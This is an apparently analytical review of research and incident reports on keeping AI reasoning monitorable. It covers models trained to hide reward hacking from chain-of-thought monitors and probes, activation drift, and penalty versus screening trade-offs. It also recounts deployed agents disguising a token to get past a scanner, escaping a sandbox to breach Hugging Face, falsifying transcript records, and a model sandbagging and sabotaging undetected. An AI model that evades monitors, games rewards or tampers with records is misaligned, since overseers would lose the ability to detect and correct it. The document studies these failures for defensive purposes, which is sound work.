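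OpenAI's attempt to produce concealment had a narrower effect. Guan and colleagues trained a model the size of o4-mini on a broad range of tasks and penalised it for mentioning three topics in its reasoning, including reward hacking. Detection became slightly harder on impossible coding tasks, but not on the other 12 evaluations. The researchers suspect that the topics came up too rarely in training for the penalty to have much effect. The pressure to conceal was far more concentrated in the Qwen experiment, where most training questions contained a hint and the model earned reward for using it and hiding that it had.

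A second OpenAI run rewarded the model for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict. The model responded mainly by writing much less, and later its reasoning was sometimes a single filler word, such as "Weasel". Detection kept getting worse even after the length stopped falling.

### Large training runs

Guan and colleagues then measured what happens without deliberate pressure. They tested early versions of o3 and GPT-5.1 Codex Max at several points during large-scale reinforcement learning. Their measure of monitorability is

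$$\text{recall} \times (1 - \text{false-positive rate}).$$

A monitor that catches 90% of cases and wrongly flags 5% of the others scores 0.855, while one that flags outputs at random half the time scores 0.25. Unlike precision, the measure doesn't depend on how common the behaviour is, which matters because that frequency changes during training.

On average, both models became easier to monitor early in training and then stayed roughly level, although GPT-5.1 Codex Max dipped considerably in the middle. Monitorability mostly rose and fell with the length of the reasoning. These results count against the idea that ordinary reinforcement learning steadily makes reasoning unreadable. But they come from only two runs at one company, and an average can hide a change in one kind of behaviour.

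That limitation became important when OpenAI discovered that it had accidentally let some of its graders, language models whose scores affect the reward, read the reasoning of models in training. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* examines OpenAI's two reassuring findings, that access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the scores and that monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected training. OpenAI also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on the monitorability score.

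Redwood Research judged that these findings removed about 80% of the extra concern that the accident had caused. The remaining concern was about rare statements. Suppose GPT-5.4 Thinking had mentioned a goal of gaining power in 0.1% of the affected runs, and the grader had marked it down only then. OpenAI used the affected grader in 1.5% of runs, so the penalty would have applied to

$$0.015 \times 0.001 = 0.000015,$$

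or 15 runs in a million. (The review gives a figure ten times higher, apparently by mistake.) The model could learn to stop making such statements without any visible change in the overall score. The reviewer put the chance that the accident had suppressed evidence of this kind at about 3%.

Even in that scenario, the reviewer expected the reasoning to reveal most harmful actions when the model attempted them. If so, a static filter for hacks would still work almost as well, but an investigator looking for signs of hidden goals could lose important evidence. OpenAI keeps the size of its training runs secret, so outsiders can't easily judge whether such a small pressure could matter.

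### The cost of keeping reasoning readable

Baker and colleagues conclude that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", meaning a somewhat less capable model or higher running costs in exchange for keeping strong optimisation pressure off the chain of thought. Some of this pressure is easy to avoid. For instance, a company that wants to show users presentable reasoning can have another model write a summary and leave the original alone.

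The pressure to save computation is harder to avoid. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Monitorability Is Trainable*, trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open OpenAI model, to reason more briefly. A judge model rated how complete and readable its reasoning was from 0 to 4. On a set of difficult science questions, the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The compression training involved no monitor, so this is a second way reasoning can become less useful to a filter without any effort to evade one.

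An operator can also accept more computing in exchange for easier monitoring when choosing a model. Guan and colleagues found that a smaller model allowed to reason for longer could roughly match a larger one that reasoned briefly. The smaller model was easier to monitor but used more computing in total. Monitoring also improved when they asked a model follow-up questions and gave the monitor the model's reasoning about them. Both methods work after training, so an operator can use them alongside a static filter.

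Anwar and colleagues tried to reduce the tax by training models to write more informative reasoning. For each prompt $x$, the model writes $n$ pairs of reasoning $z$ and output $o$. The basic reward for pair $i$ is

$$r_i = \frac{1}{|o_i|}\log\frac{\pi(o_i\mid x,z_i)}{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{k}\pi(o_i\mid x,z_k)},$$

where $\pi$ is the probability the model gives to the output and $|o_i|$ is the output's length in tokens. If a program is equally likely after every piece of reasoning, the fraction is 1 and the reward is zero. If it is 2.5 times as likely after its own reasoning as on average, the reward is positive. Vague reasoning that would fit an honest program as well as a hack therefore earns little. The method uses no monitor's verdicts, so it doesn't show the model which monitor to evade.

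A model could satisfy this reward with a private code, in which a harmless-looking word leads to a particular hack. To discourage this, the researchers limited how far the model could change the outputs that follow a given piece of reasoning. They also concentrated the training on the least informative reasoning so that a few very clear examples couldn't raise the average on their own.

They tested the method on a small Qwen model they had first trained to pass visible programming tests while evading a reasoning monitor. Hidden tests showed which programs really worked.

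| Model | Hacks | Real solutions | Hacks flagged | Other programs flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained to evade the monitor | 86.3% | 11.2% | 1.4% | 2.9% |
| After training for informative reasoning | 10.7% | 20.7% | 54.5% | 20.1% |
| Same training, with limits on changes | 26.6% | 48.6% | 37.4% | 3.9% |

Before the repair, the monitor flagged hacks less often than other programs, so a flag was slight evidence that a program was not a hack. With the full method, a flag raised the odds that a program was a hack nearly tenfold, and undetected hacks fell from about 85% of all programs to about 17%. Without the limits, undetected hacks fell to about 5%, but more than two-thirds of the programs were neither hacks nor real solutions.

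Much of the improvement came from the model hacking far less often. The remaining hacks were easier to catch than before, but the monitor still missed more than 60% of them. A developer who has damaged a model's reasoning can't assume this treatment will fully restore it.

The models in these experiments also used fairly simple forms of concealment, such as leaving out their intentions, shortening their reasoning or writing something harmless instead. *Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (2026) reports that models learn to hide a known message in ordinary text much more easily than they learn to carry out hidden calculations in it. A reasoning filter may therefore still detect hacks that require extended written planning after it can no longer detect simpler ones.

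## Training experiments with detectors that read activations

Researchers have added a probe's score to the reward to test whether a model can learn to hide the signal the probe reads.

### Four outcomes of a probe penalty

Taufeeque, Heimersheim and colleagues (2026), in *The Obfuscation Atlas*, trained models on programming tasks that a model could pass by hard-coding the expected test results. For example, a task might ask for a function that counts the vowels in a word, with tests that try only "apple" and "sky". A deception probe read the model's activations, and a high probe score lowered the reward. The researchers distinguish four outcomes.

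| Outcome | What the model writes | Probe reacts to the trained model | Probe reacts to an untrained copy reading the same text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | A loop that counts vowels | No | No |
| Openly deceptive | A program that returns 2 for "apple" and 0 for "sky" | Yes | Yes |
| Obfuscated policy | The same program, with a comment calling the two answers a shortcut for common words | No | No |
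| Obfuscated activations | The same program without the comment | No | Yes |

If only the activations have changed, a filter that reads text still has a good chance of catching the hard-coded answers. A misleading comment may get past both this filter and one that reads activations.

Taufeeque and colleagues found that obfuscated activations arose with or without a probe penalty, because the model's internal representations drifted during training. The penalty encouraged only obfuscated policies, typically hacks with a justification. Wong and colleagues list the study among those that needed prompting, fine-tuning or a length penalty to start reward hacking, so the hacking may not have been entirely spontaneous.

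The mathematics of reinforcement learning gives a reason to expect this result. Let $s_\theta(y)$ be the probe's score when a model with weights $\theta$ writes the text $y$, and let $\pi_\theta(y)$ be the probability that it writes that text. A change in the weights can alter the average score in two ways:

$$\nabla_\theta\,\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)] = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[s_\theta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)]}_{\text{different text}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\nabla_\theta s_\theta(y)]}_{\text{different activations for the same text}}.$$

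Ordinary reinforcement learning uses only the first term. It compares answers the model has produced and makes the better-rewarded ones more frequent. The model has only one set of activations for a given text at any point in training, so this comparison is never between two versions of the same hack with different activations. A developer can add the second term by having the training algorithm calculate how each weight affects the probe's output, which directly pushes the activations away from what the probe detects.

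By this argument, an ordinary penalty cannot directly push the activations to change, but they can still change as a side effect, much as training on outputs can change a model's reasoning.

### How a KL penalty limits the change

Developers often subtract a second penalty, the KL penalty, to keep the trained model's KL divergence from the original model small. The training objective is then the average of

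$$r(y) - \lambda\,s(y)$$

minus $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0)$, where $r$ is the reward for the task, $\pi_0$ is the original model, and $\lambda$ and $\beta$ set the strength of the two penalties. If the probe's score for each text stayed fixed and training reached its optimum, the model would write each answer with probability

$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_0(y)\,e^{(r(y)-\lambda s(y))/\beta}.$$

An answer the original model rarely wrote therefore needs a large advantage in reward to become common, and the advantage it needs grows with $\beta$.

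In an invented example, the original model writes 100 open hacks and one disguised hack for every 100,000 honest answers. A hack earns one point more than an honest answer. The probe scores every open hack 0.9 and everything else 0.

| KL weight $\beta$ | Probe penalty $\lambda$ | Honest | Open hacks | Disguised hacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 4% | 95% | 1% |
| 0.1 | 1 | 82% | 0.2% | 18% |
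| 0.2 | 0 | 87% | 13% | 0.1% |
| 0.2 | 1 | 99.7% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

With the weaker KL penalty, adding the probe penalty removes nearly all open hacks but makes disguised hacks about 19 times as common. The stronger KL penalty limits disguised hacks because the original model almost never wrote them. Taufeeque and colleagues likewise found that combining sufficiently strong KL and probe penalties could produce honest models.

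A KL penalty also holds back useful learning, since the original model may produce correct solutions to a hard problem as rarely as disguised hacks. The penalty restricts the model's outputs directly but its activations only indirectly. Wong and colleagues used a KL weight of just 0.001, so their experiments show little about what a strong KL penalty can achieve.

### Penalties and screening

Wong, Engels and Nanda published a first version of their experiments in December 2025 as *Steering RL Training*. As in the later version, Qwen3-4B could earn full reward on programming puzzles by replacing the function that ran the tests. Before training, it hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. After training without intervention, it hacked in 79% of evaluation cases. In another 14%, it solved the puzzle but replaced the test function anyway.

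The researchers compared penalties with screening, which drops flagged answers from the update so that the model learns nothing from them. They ran each combination of monitor and method three times.

With a monitor given the correct labels for which answers were hacks, the penalty reduced hacking to about 0% and screening reduced it to 0.9%. The models trained with either method solved more puzzles than a model trained without the loophole. With a probe, no penalised run learned to hack, but one of the three screened runs did. Claude Haiku 4.5, acting as a judge, was only about 50% accurate during training, though it flagged 85% to 95% of hacks. Penalising the answers it flagged gave some protection, but two of the three runs that used it for screening learned to hack.

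Penalties again prevented hacking better than screening with simulated monitors that were 90% or 70% accurate. Across all the monitors, four screened runs ended with hacking in more than 20% of answers, compared with one penalised run, which used the 90% monitor.

The rewards explain how a fairly accurate monitor could fail. A program earned 0.5 for valid formatting and another 3 for passing the tests, and the penalty was 3. If the monitor caught 90% of hacks, the average reward for a hack was

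$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 3.5 = 0.8.$$

A wrong answer earned 0.5, so hacking still earned more on average on puzzles that the model couldn't solve. A penalty of 4 would have lowered the average reward for a hack to −0.1, but it would also have taken more reward from honest answers that were wrongly flagged.

Easier puzzles reduce this incentive. In the later study, Wong and colleagues found that every unmonitored run learned to hack on the standard puzzles, but only 60% did on an easier set.

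Screening can also fail when a monitor drops most of the answers, because the few that remain have a large influence on the update. Suppose it drops 200 of 256 answers, all of them honest, and misses 20 hacks among the remaining 56. Hacks were under 8% of the original answers, but they make up 36% of the answers the model learns from. In one run screened with the judge, the model's answers grew to more than 1,000 tokens, and the judge was much less accurate on long answers.

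Less accurate monitors also made the model worse at programming, because they penalised or dropped more honest work. At the same monitor accuracy, models trained with screening solved about 2.3 percentage points more puzzles than those trained with penalties. A developer may therefore have to choose between better protection against hacking and a slightly more capable model.

### What ten runs changed

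Three runs turned out to be too few. When Wong and colleagues later repeated the main experiments ten times each and trained for 400 steps instead of 200, screening with perfect knowledge of the hacks failed in four of the ten runs.

This can happen because a perfect monitor for successful hacks doesn't flag answers that replace the test function but also solve the puzzle correctly. Those answers aren't hacks by the researchers' definition, so the model keeps its reward for them. Screening removes the successful hacks without discouraging them, while the habit of replacing the test function grows. The surviving behaviour was visible but fell outside the filter's definition of a hack, whereas in the theory of selection, concealed hacks survived because the filter couldn't recognise them.

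The good results with a probe penalty also disappeared in most runs, probably because the researchers had changed the probe. The first study used a probe trained on hacks of the same kind, while the later study mainly used a general deception probe trained on examples of lying, flattery and deliberate underperformance. On test answers from the programming task, the general probe caught 51% of hacks and wrongly flagged about 10% of the other answers. When the researchers instead trained a probe on hacks from three unmonitored runs, it caught 92% of hacks in testing and suppressed hacking during training, but a developer can build such a probe only after discovering the hack.

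General probes can still help if the developer accepts many false alarms. In the medical task, a model earned partial reward for agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. An ordinary penalty from a flattery probe had no effect. With screening, easier questions and a much lower threshold, the rate of wrong agreement fell by 22 percentage points, to the level of a model trained without that reward. At this threshold the probe caught 75% of the bad answers in a test set but also flagged 48% of the others. That many false alarms are tolerable in training because each one removes only a training example, but a static filter that blocked half of all harmless answers would be useless.

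### Penalties when the hacks are known

Khalifa and colleagues tested penalties without using a probe. In their arithmetic puzzle, a model can hack only by changing the test file or the numbers in the problem, so a program that compares the files with the originals finds every hack. The model can't hide an edit from this program by changing its wording or its activations.

The experiments began with Qwen2.5-7B fine-tuned on o4-mini's solutions, including the few that cheated. After reinforcement learning, this model hacked in more than 96% of final test cases. Without the fine-tuning, it did not learn to hack.

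The researchers then reduced the reward for a hack by $p$:

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{honest solution} \\ 1-p & \text{hack} \\ 0 & \text{failed test.} \end{cases}$$

All three penalties tested (0.25, 0.5 and 0.75) brought hacking below 20%, and the model kept getting better at solving the puzzles. Larger penalties reduced hacking faster.

These penalties worked even though a hack always earned more than a failure, probably because this kind of training compares several answers to the same puzzle. Suppose $p$ is 0.25, half the answers are honest and half are hacks. The average reward is 0.875, so the hacks fall below it and become less common. If no answer is honest, the hacks score higher than the failures and become more common. A mild penalty can therefore be enough when the model can solve most of its tasks, but harder tasks need a larger one.

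Instructions in the prompt suppressed hacking faster but damaged the model's work. The share of correct solutions fell to zero with the stricter of two warnings against changing the tests, and settled near 40% with the milder one. Removing all the cheats from the fine-tuning data before reinforcement learning began worked best. Hacking stayed near zero, and the model solved about 78% of puzzles. This required knowing exactly which solutions were cheats. The experiment doesn't show how many cheats an imperfect filter could leave behind without hacking returning.

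The penalty also had some effect outside the puzzle. On HumanEval, a public set of programming problems, hacks fell from 38% to 15% of the solutions that passed the visible tests. On harder problems, they fell from 14% to 3%. A separate language model judged these cases, and its agreement with human reviewers was moderate to substantial.

### Whether the models learned to fool the probe

Wong and colleagues disagree with the Obfuscation Atlas about what an ordinary probe penalty does to a model's activations. They measured representation drift, which is the probe's score on the trained model minus its score on the original model. If the probe's score on a hack falls from 0.8 to 0.5 after training, the drift is −0.3.

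In runs with the general deception probe as a penalty, drift averaged −0.24. The models first learned to write hacks that the probe would have missed from the start. Their activations shifted later, once hacking was already common. Wong and colleagues conclude that the penalty was enough to teach the models to evade the probe by shifting their activations, even though the training algorithm had no access to the probe's inner workings. Results from probes at five layers support this. Drift was strongest at layer 22, which the penalty used, weaker at layer 18, absent at layer 9, and slightly positive at layers 27 and 35.

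A member of the Atlas team accepts that the probe stopped working but suggests instead that a model trained on its own hacks gradually stops representing them as deceptive. The probe's score would then fall without the model adapting specifically to the probe.

The Atlas researcher tested this with a 20-question quiz about whether overriding an evaluation is acceptable. The original model endorsed overriding in 6 answers, a model trained without a probe in 10, and a model trained against the probe in 14. The model trained without a probe also drifted by −0.17 on a fixed set of hacks.

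The researcher also fine-tuned the original model directly on text from the models that had evaded the probe. This training didn't use a probe, but the drift was −0.27, compared with −0.25 for a model trained against the probe. Training on disguised hacks that the original model wrote on request also caused a drift, of −0.13. The researcher argues that the probe at layer 22 was the best at recognising deception, so a change in how the model represents deception should be most visible there.

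The fine-tuning test is strong evidence that text alone can cause the drift. But the penalty may still be partly responsible, because it had shaped that text. Hacks from penalised runs were more misleading. One included a fake test that printed plausible output, whereas in a hack from an unpenalised run, a comment labelled the answer a placeholder. The penalty may have favoured disguised hacks, and training on those may then have changed the activations. This explanation would be consistent with the Atlas team's mathematics.

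Some runs are harder to explain by a change in the model's view of hacking. In one, the probe's threshold was so low that it flagged about 60% of answers at the start. The model never hacked, so every flag was a false alarm, but by the end the probe flagged almost nothing and drift had reached about −0.2. In a few other runs, where drift averaged −0.62, the model stopped trying to solve the puzzles and wrote programs such as one that printed "Hello, world!". These models had no successful hacks to learn from, so something else about the penalty or the text it favoured must have moved their activations.

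The runs screened with a probe also support Wong and colleagues, because they showed no drift even though some learned to hack. If training on hacks were enough to cause drift, the runs that learned to hack should have drifted too, as the unmonitored model in the follow-up did. The two results are not fully comparable, because the follow-up measured drift on a fixed set of hacks. Earlier work that Wong and colleagues cite also found that models shift their activations when a probe's score makes up most of the reward.

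### A fixed probe on an updated model

Both groups agree that developers should check whether a probe still works after training. For a static filter, the more important finding is that drift occurs even without a penalty, because an operator who keeps the probe out of training can still lose recall when the developer updates the model.

The general deception probe flagged answers that scored at least 0.48. If an update lowered every score by 0.17, a hack that used to score 0.60 would score 0.43 and no longer be flagged. The loss of recall would depend on how many hacks used to score between 0.48 and 0.65. The 0.17 drop comes from training that heavily rewarded hacking, so a routine update could shift scores much less.

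An operator can measure drift by running the old and new models on the same set of labelled hacks and comparing the probe's scores. If the scores are lower for the new model, the operator can train a new probe on its activations. This test doesn't show whether the new model has learned to write different hacks. In the biography task, for instance, a probe for invented facts caught 68% of bad answers in its test data but only about 30% of those that emerged during training.

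Another option is to keep the old model unchanged, run it on the new model's text, and apply the probe to the old model's activations. This prevents drift but requires running a second model, and the probe can no longer show what the new model represented while writing.

Replacing the probe with a filter that reads text doesn't guarantee better detection either. Wong and colleagues gave three other judges the answers from three runs in which a model had trained against a large Qwen judge. The original judge's accuracy had fallen by 43%, and the other judges' accuracy had fallen by 30% to 34%, although the model had never trained against them. An operator who inherits a model with this history would need to test each new filter on the model's current hacks, even if the filter had done well on an older benchmark.

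## Observations from deployed agents

Companies that run agents every day keep records of what their monitors flag. These records can show that somebody caught an event, but not how many events the monitors missed. They also can't establish that a trigger caused concealment, because the companies rarely run the same agents on the same tasks without the monitor. Most of these records come from the developer of the model that misbehaved.

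### Internal coding agents at OpenAI

*OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system that OpenAI disclosed in March 2026. The monitor, OpenAI's reasoning model GPT-5.4 Thinking, reads the whole conversation, including the user's and developer's messages, the agent's chain of thought, its tool calls and their results. Within 30 minutes of the end of a session, it assigns a category and a severity level and alerts staff to suspicious cases.

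Over five months, the monitor processed tens of millions of trajectories. About 1,000 conversations set off moderate alerts, many of them because OpenAI staff were testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which covers rare and serious misalignment such as coherent scheming.

The lack of top-level alerts is only as reassuring as the monitor's recall. If incidents occur independently and the monitor flags none, the expected number of incidents in the traffic is, with 95% confidence, at most

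$$\frac{3}{\text{recall}}.$$

With 90% recall the limit is about three incidents, and with 1% recall it is 300. OpenAI says it can't yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real traffic, so nobody knows which figure is closer to the truth.

The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported through other channels, and it found further cases. But employees mostly report what is easy to notice, so this is weak evidence that it catches concealed misbehaviour. OpenAI's latest monitor performed perfectly in a separate test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, though OpenAI concedes that the test is easier than real use in several respects. Less than 0.1% of traffic, mainly from custom or local setups, is not monitored, which could still be almost 20,000 out of 20 million trajectories.

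In one session, an agent hit an "Access is denied" error and tried several ways around it. It disguised suspicious content and split the work into steps that each looked harmless, then switched to a method that respected the restriction. OpenAI decided that the wording of its own developer prompt had encouraged this and rewrote the prompt. Similar incidents then became rarer but did not stop. The episode resembles concealment that arises through retrying, but the agent was reacting to an access control, not to the monitor, which read the session only afterwards.

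### An agent that got past a scanner

OpenAI saw similar behaviour in a model designed to work alone for very long periods. According to OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026), earlier models stopped when they reached the limits of their sandbox, an isolated environment meant to contain them, but this model often kept looking for a way out. It once spent an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox so that it could publish a result on a public website. The benchmark's instructions asked for publication there, but the model had also been told to post its results only on Slack, a workplace messaging service.

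In another case, the model evaded a filter. It noticed that other systems had submitted successful private solutions to its problem, and it tried to retrieve them. A scanner blocked the attempt because it detected an access token. The model then disguised the token so that the scanner no longer recognised it. It said openly, in both its reasoning and its comments to the user, that it was working around the scanner.

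The disguise therefore hid what the model was doing from the scanner, but not from a monitor that reads reasoning or even from an attentive user. The order of events and the model's stated purpose suggest that the block prompted the disguise. OpenAI has not published matched runs without the scanner, so the case can't show how often blocks have this effect or whether they increase total concealed misbehaviour.

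Each step in such a sequence can look acceptable by itself, so OpenAI added a monitor that judges the whole trajectory as it develops. An invented example shows the advantage. Suppose a session has five steps, each three times as likely in a misaligned run as in an honest one. If the steps are otherwise independent, the likelihood ratio for the sequence is

$$3^5 = 243.$$

A filter with a threshold of 100 would pass all five steps if it judged them separately, but it would flag the sequence.

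The new monitor can pause a session and alert the user, who can let the agent continue if the alarm was false. This limits the disruption from false alarms, but it leaves the decision to someone who may be eager to get the task finished.

OpenAI paused internal use of the model while it made these changes. It then replayed a small set of the situations in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught considerably more misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged all the missed ones low severity. One of these was a command that would have stopped every process the model had permission to stop on the machine. It timed out before taking effect, and OpenAI might have rated it differently otherwise.

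The replay has other limits. The model doesn't repeat the same misaligned action every time, partly because of randomness and partly because OpenAI couldn't reconstruct each environment perfectly. The test cases also came from the failures that had prompted the new safeguards, so they provide little evidence about unfamiliar ones. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in several weeks of renewed use, but it had also trained the model to remember instructions better during long sessions, so this result doesn't show how much the monitor contributed.

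### Alarms before the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI security test escaped their sandbox and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can find and exploit weaknesses in software. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, the company had switched off certain safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. It had focused its monitoring of the models' reasoning on internal coding work rather than research tests like this one, and its alerts came from general security and system monitoring.

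The agents had been communicating through a shared software store, which they used as a message board. OpenAI had several chances to notice.

| Date | What OpenAI noticed | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw message-board activity and forbidden internet access | The agents' activity continued |
| 27 June | A security tool flagged scanning of the internal network | Responders traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test need not stop |
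| 5 July | Staff investigated an outage and found that agents had taken administrator control of the store | OpenAI rebuilt the store and resumed security tests on 7 July |
| 11–13 July | No alert led OpenAI to the intrusion while it was under way | Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual account activity | OpenAI stopped the test and connected its agents to the intrusion the next day |

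Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these signals as both missed and ignored. The June alert counts as ignored, since the tool worked and responders found the message board. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, argues that detecting misbehaviour in one trajectory is different from raising a useful alarm across millions. The incident supports his argument and also shows that a correct alarm can achieve nothing if its recipients misjudge what it means. On 5 and 6 July, the incident response leaders did not realise how significant the agents' communication was.

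OpenAI has since extended its monitoring of reasoning to training and testing, and aims to cover every workload in which a model can use tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of detecting a problem, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. On 27 June, the default was to let the test continue. OpenAI is also building a way to end tests automatically if nobody answers.

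According to OpenAI, its current reasoning monitor would have caught the early activity and paged the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. This is plausible, because the models wrote openly about their attempts to deceive the automated graders. But by the time OpenAI made the claim, it had used hindsight to improve its detection of such behaviour. OpenAI also claims only that the monitor would have raised an alert, which might not have stopped the breach. The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the intrusion and did not prevent it.

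OpenAI's auto-review mode, like Anthropic's classifier for Claude Code, uses a second model to check certain commands before they run. In preliminary tests on finished runs, it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. It might still not have stopped the attack, because a blocked agent could have changed its approach.

### Agents that tampered with their records

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) gives the fullest evidence of what the agents tried to hide. Two researchers from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI and reviewed about 1,300 transcripts. They found that roughly 1,200 agents used the message board and about 700 joined the attack.

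Many agents assumed in their reasoning that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and reject answers obtained by forbidden means. OpenAI had not set up any such check, but the agents worked hard to defeat the one they imagined, and they developed a way to make the record show one command while a different one ran. METR found clear signs of this in at least 96 transcripts, about 7% of the total. Every case it found was a small test of the method.

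The agents did not try to disguise their reasoning, although a scorer with the full transcript could have read it. METR isn't sure why. One possible explanation it gives is that OpenAI tries to avoid training on chains of thought, so the models may have learned to disregard whether scorers read them. Agents often wrote about evading automated security checks, but very rarely about evading people.

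Here, expecting a check was enough to make the agent attempt concealment, without any trigger. But the check it imagined was a scorer that would decide whether it succeeded at its task. A filter that only writes to a log gives an agent much less reason to evade it.

The agents also had little to gain from honest work. Of ExploitGym's 898 tasks, 198 remained unsolved by any model after many attempts, and these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. An unsolved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as a solved one. The payoff argument predicts this when honest work has almost no value. An operator could reduce the pressure by removing impossible tasks or by letting agents report that they are stuck.

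Falsified records are a particular danger for filters that read only actions. In METR's cases, the steps that prepared the falsification were still visible in the transcript, so a filter that read the whole trajectory could have caught them. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed changed the logs that its graders or monitors read. This seems to conflict with METR's finding that outputs were altered in the transcripts OpenAI supplied, unless the monitors read a different copy.

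METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, to search the transcripts, and those searches missed several known cases of tampering. More skilful tampering would have been harder to find. OpenAI set the scope of the investigation and could remove non-public information from the published account. *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem* criticises OpenAI's own report for quoting almost none of the models' reasoning, which makes the report's claims about that reasoning hard for outsiders to check.

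### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI released its next flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra controls its chain of thought better than GPT-5.6 Sol and is less likely to include incriminating information in it. When researchers pushed Astra to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on tests without detection, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks without alerting OpenAI's internal monitors. In a test of whether models can shape their reasoning on request, Astra succeeded in 60.9% of chains of thought of 750 to 1,250 tokens, and Sol in 16.1%.

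Most of this evidence comes from tests in which researchers asked models to evade monitoring, but one result involved no such request. Gizmodo's *OpenAI says humans need to be able to monitor how AI thinks* quotes OpenAI's finding that "simply informing the model" of a reasoning monitor can make it shorten its reasoning disproportionately. This is more direct evidence than any record of incidents on whether a static filter can change behaviour, because it concerns the effect of telling a model that it is monitored.

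The result comes from one evaluation, and shorter reasoning does not necessarily mean more misbehaviour. Still, telling an agent about a reasoning filter may leave less reasoning for the filter to check, even if the filter never triggers and nobody trains on its verdicts.

Full-context monitors, which read a model's actions and their results as well as its reasoning, don't remove the problem entirely. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes OpenAI's finding that Astra has "significantly lower full-context monitorability" than Sol at most output lengths. An OpenAI researcher maintains that such monitors still work reliably in practice, and in some sabotage tests a monitor that read Astra's actions was much harder for it to evade than one that read only its reasoning.

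OpenAI has seen no sign that Astra can hide complex reasoning inside unrelated text. It concludes that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. Critics object that a model can write out the innocent parts of a harmful task and leave out its purpose. For example, an agent might plan an ordinary code change in detail without mentioning the weakness it intends to add. The limit on evasion would then apply only to harmful tasks that require incriminating reasoning, rather than to all tasks that require reasoning.

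Lower monitorability also makes it harder to tell whether a model behaves better. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for more serious misbehaviour as Sol. OpenAI cites this as evidence of better alignment. Suppose Sol received 100 flags from a monitor with 90% recall, which implies about 111 incidents. Astra's 50 flags would imply about 56 incidents at the same recall, but 111 if recall had fallen to 45%. A fall that large seems unlikely for a monitor that also reads actions, but a smaller one would still exaggerate the improvement. In a September update to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI cautions that an absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

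OpenAI now monitors for misalignment whenever outside customers use Astra with tools, at what it calls "significant compute cost". It treats the monitoring as an extra layer of protection and relies mainly on the model's alignment.

OpenAI researchers attribute the decline in monitorability to greater capability, not to pressure on the reasoning or changes in the model's design. Critics doubt that capability explains all of it, because the decline was steeper than expected from earlier models. They point out that Astra uses some recurrent depth, which lets a model compute more without writing anything, as in the looped models described earlier. They also suspect that newer training data contains many descriptions of how laboratories monitor reasoning. If those descriptions contributed to the decline, publicity about filters could make later models harder to monitor even if no filter's verdict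 was used to train them. Nobody has published a test of this idea.

### Keeping reasoning away from graders

OpenAI concluded from the experiments by Baker and colleagues that penalised models learn to hide their intent (*Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models*, 2025). It therefore tries to keep chains of thought away from the graders that set rewards.

The accidents at OpenAI and Anthropic weakened this separation by exposing reasoning to graders, and the companies' disclosures cover only the errors they found. A customer who puts a static filter on a model's reasoning cannot independently confirm that graders did not influence that reasoning during training.

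Feedback can also reach the model through the people who read the alerts. OpenAI rewrote a prompt after its coding-agent monitor flagged repeated workarounds, and it used the long-running model's failures to create new tests and training. After the Hugging Face incident, it planned to use reward models that discourage misaligned behaviour more widely, and to set thresholds for intervening in training when such behaviour appears. If those reward models are given the model's reasoning, they would put the pressure on it that OpenAI has tried to avoid. Even if they are given only actions and outputs, the training could still affect the reasoning.

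These responses are sensible, because ignoring the alerts would leave known problems in place. But once developers use a monitor's alerts to guide such changes, the monitor is no longer an independent check on the next model.
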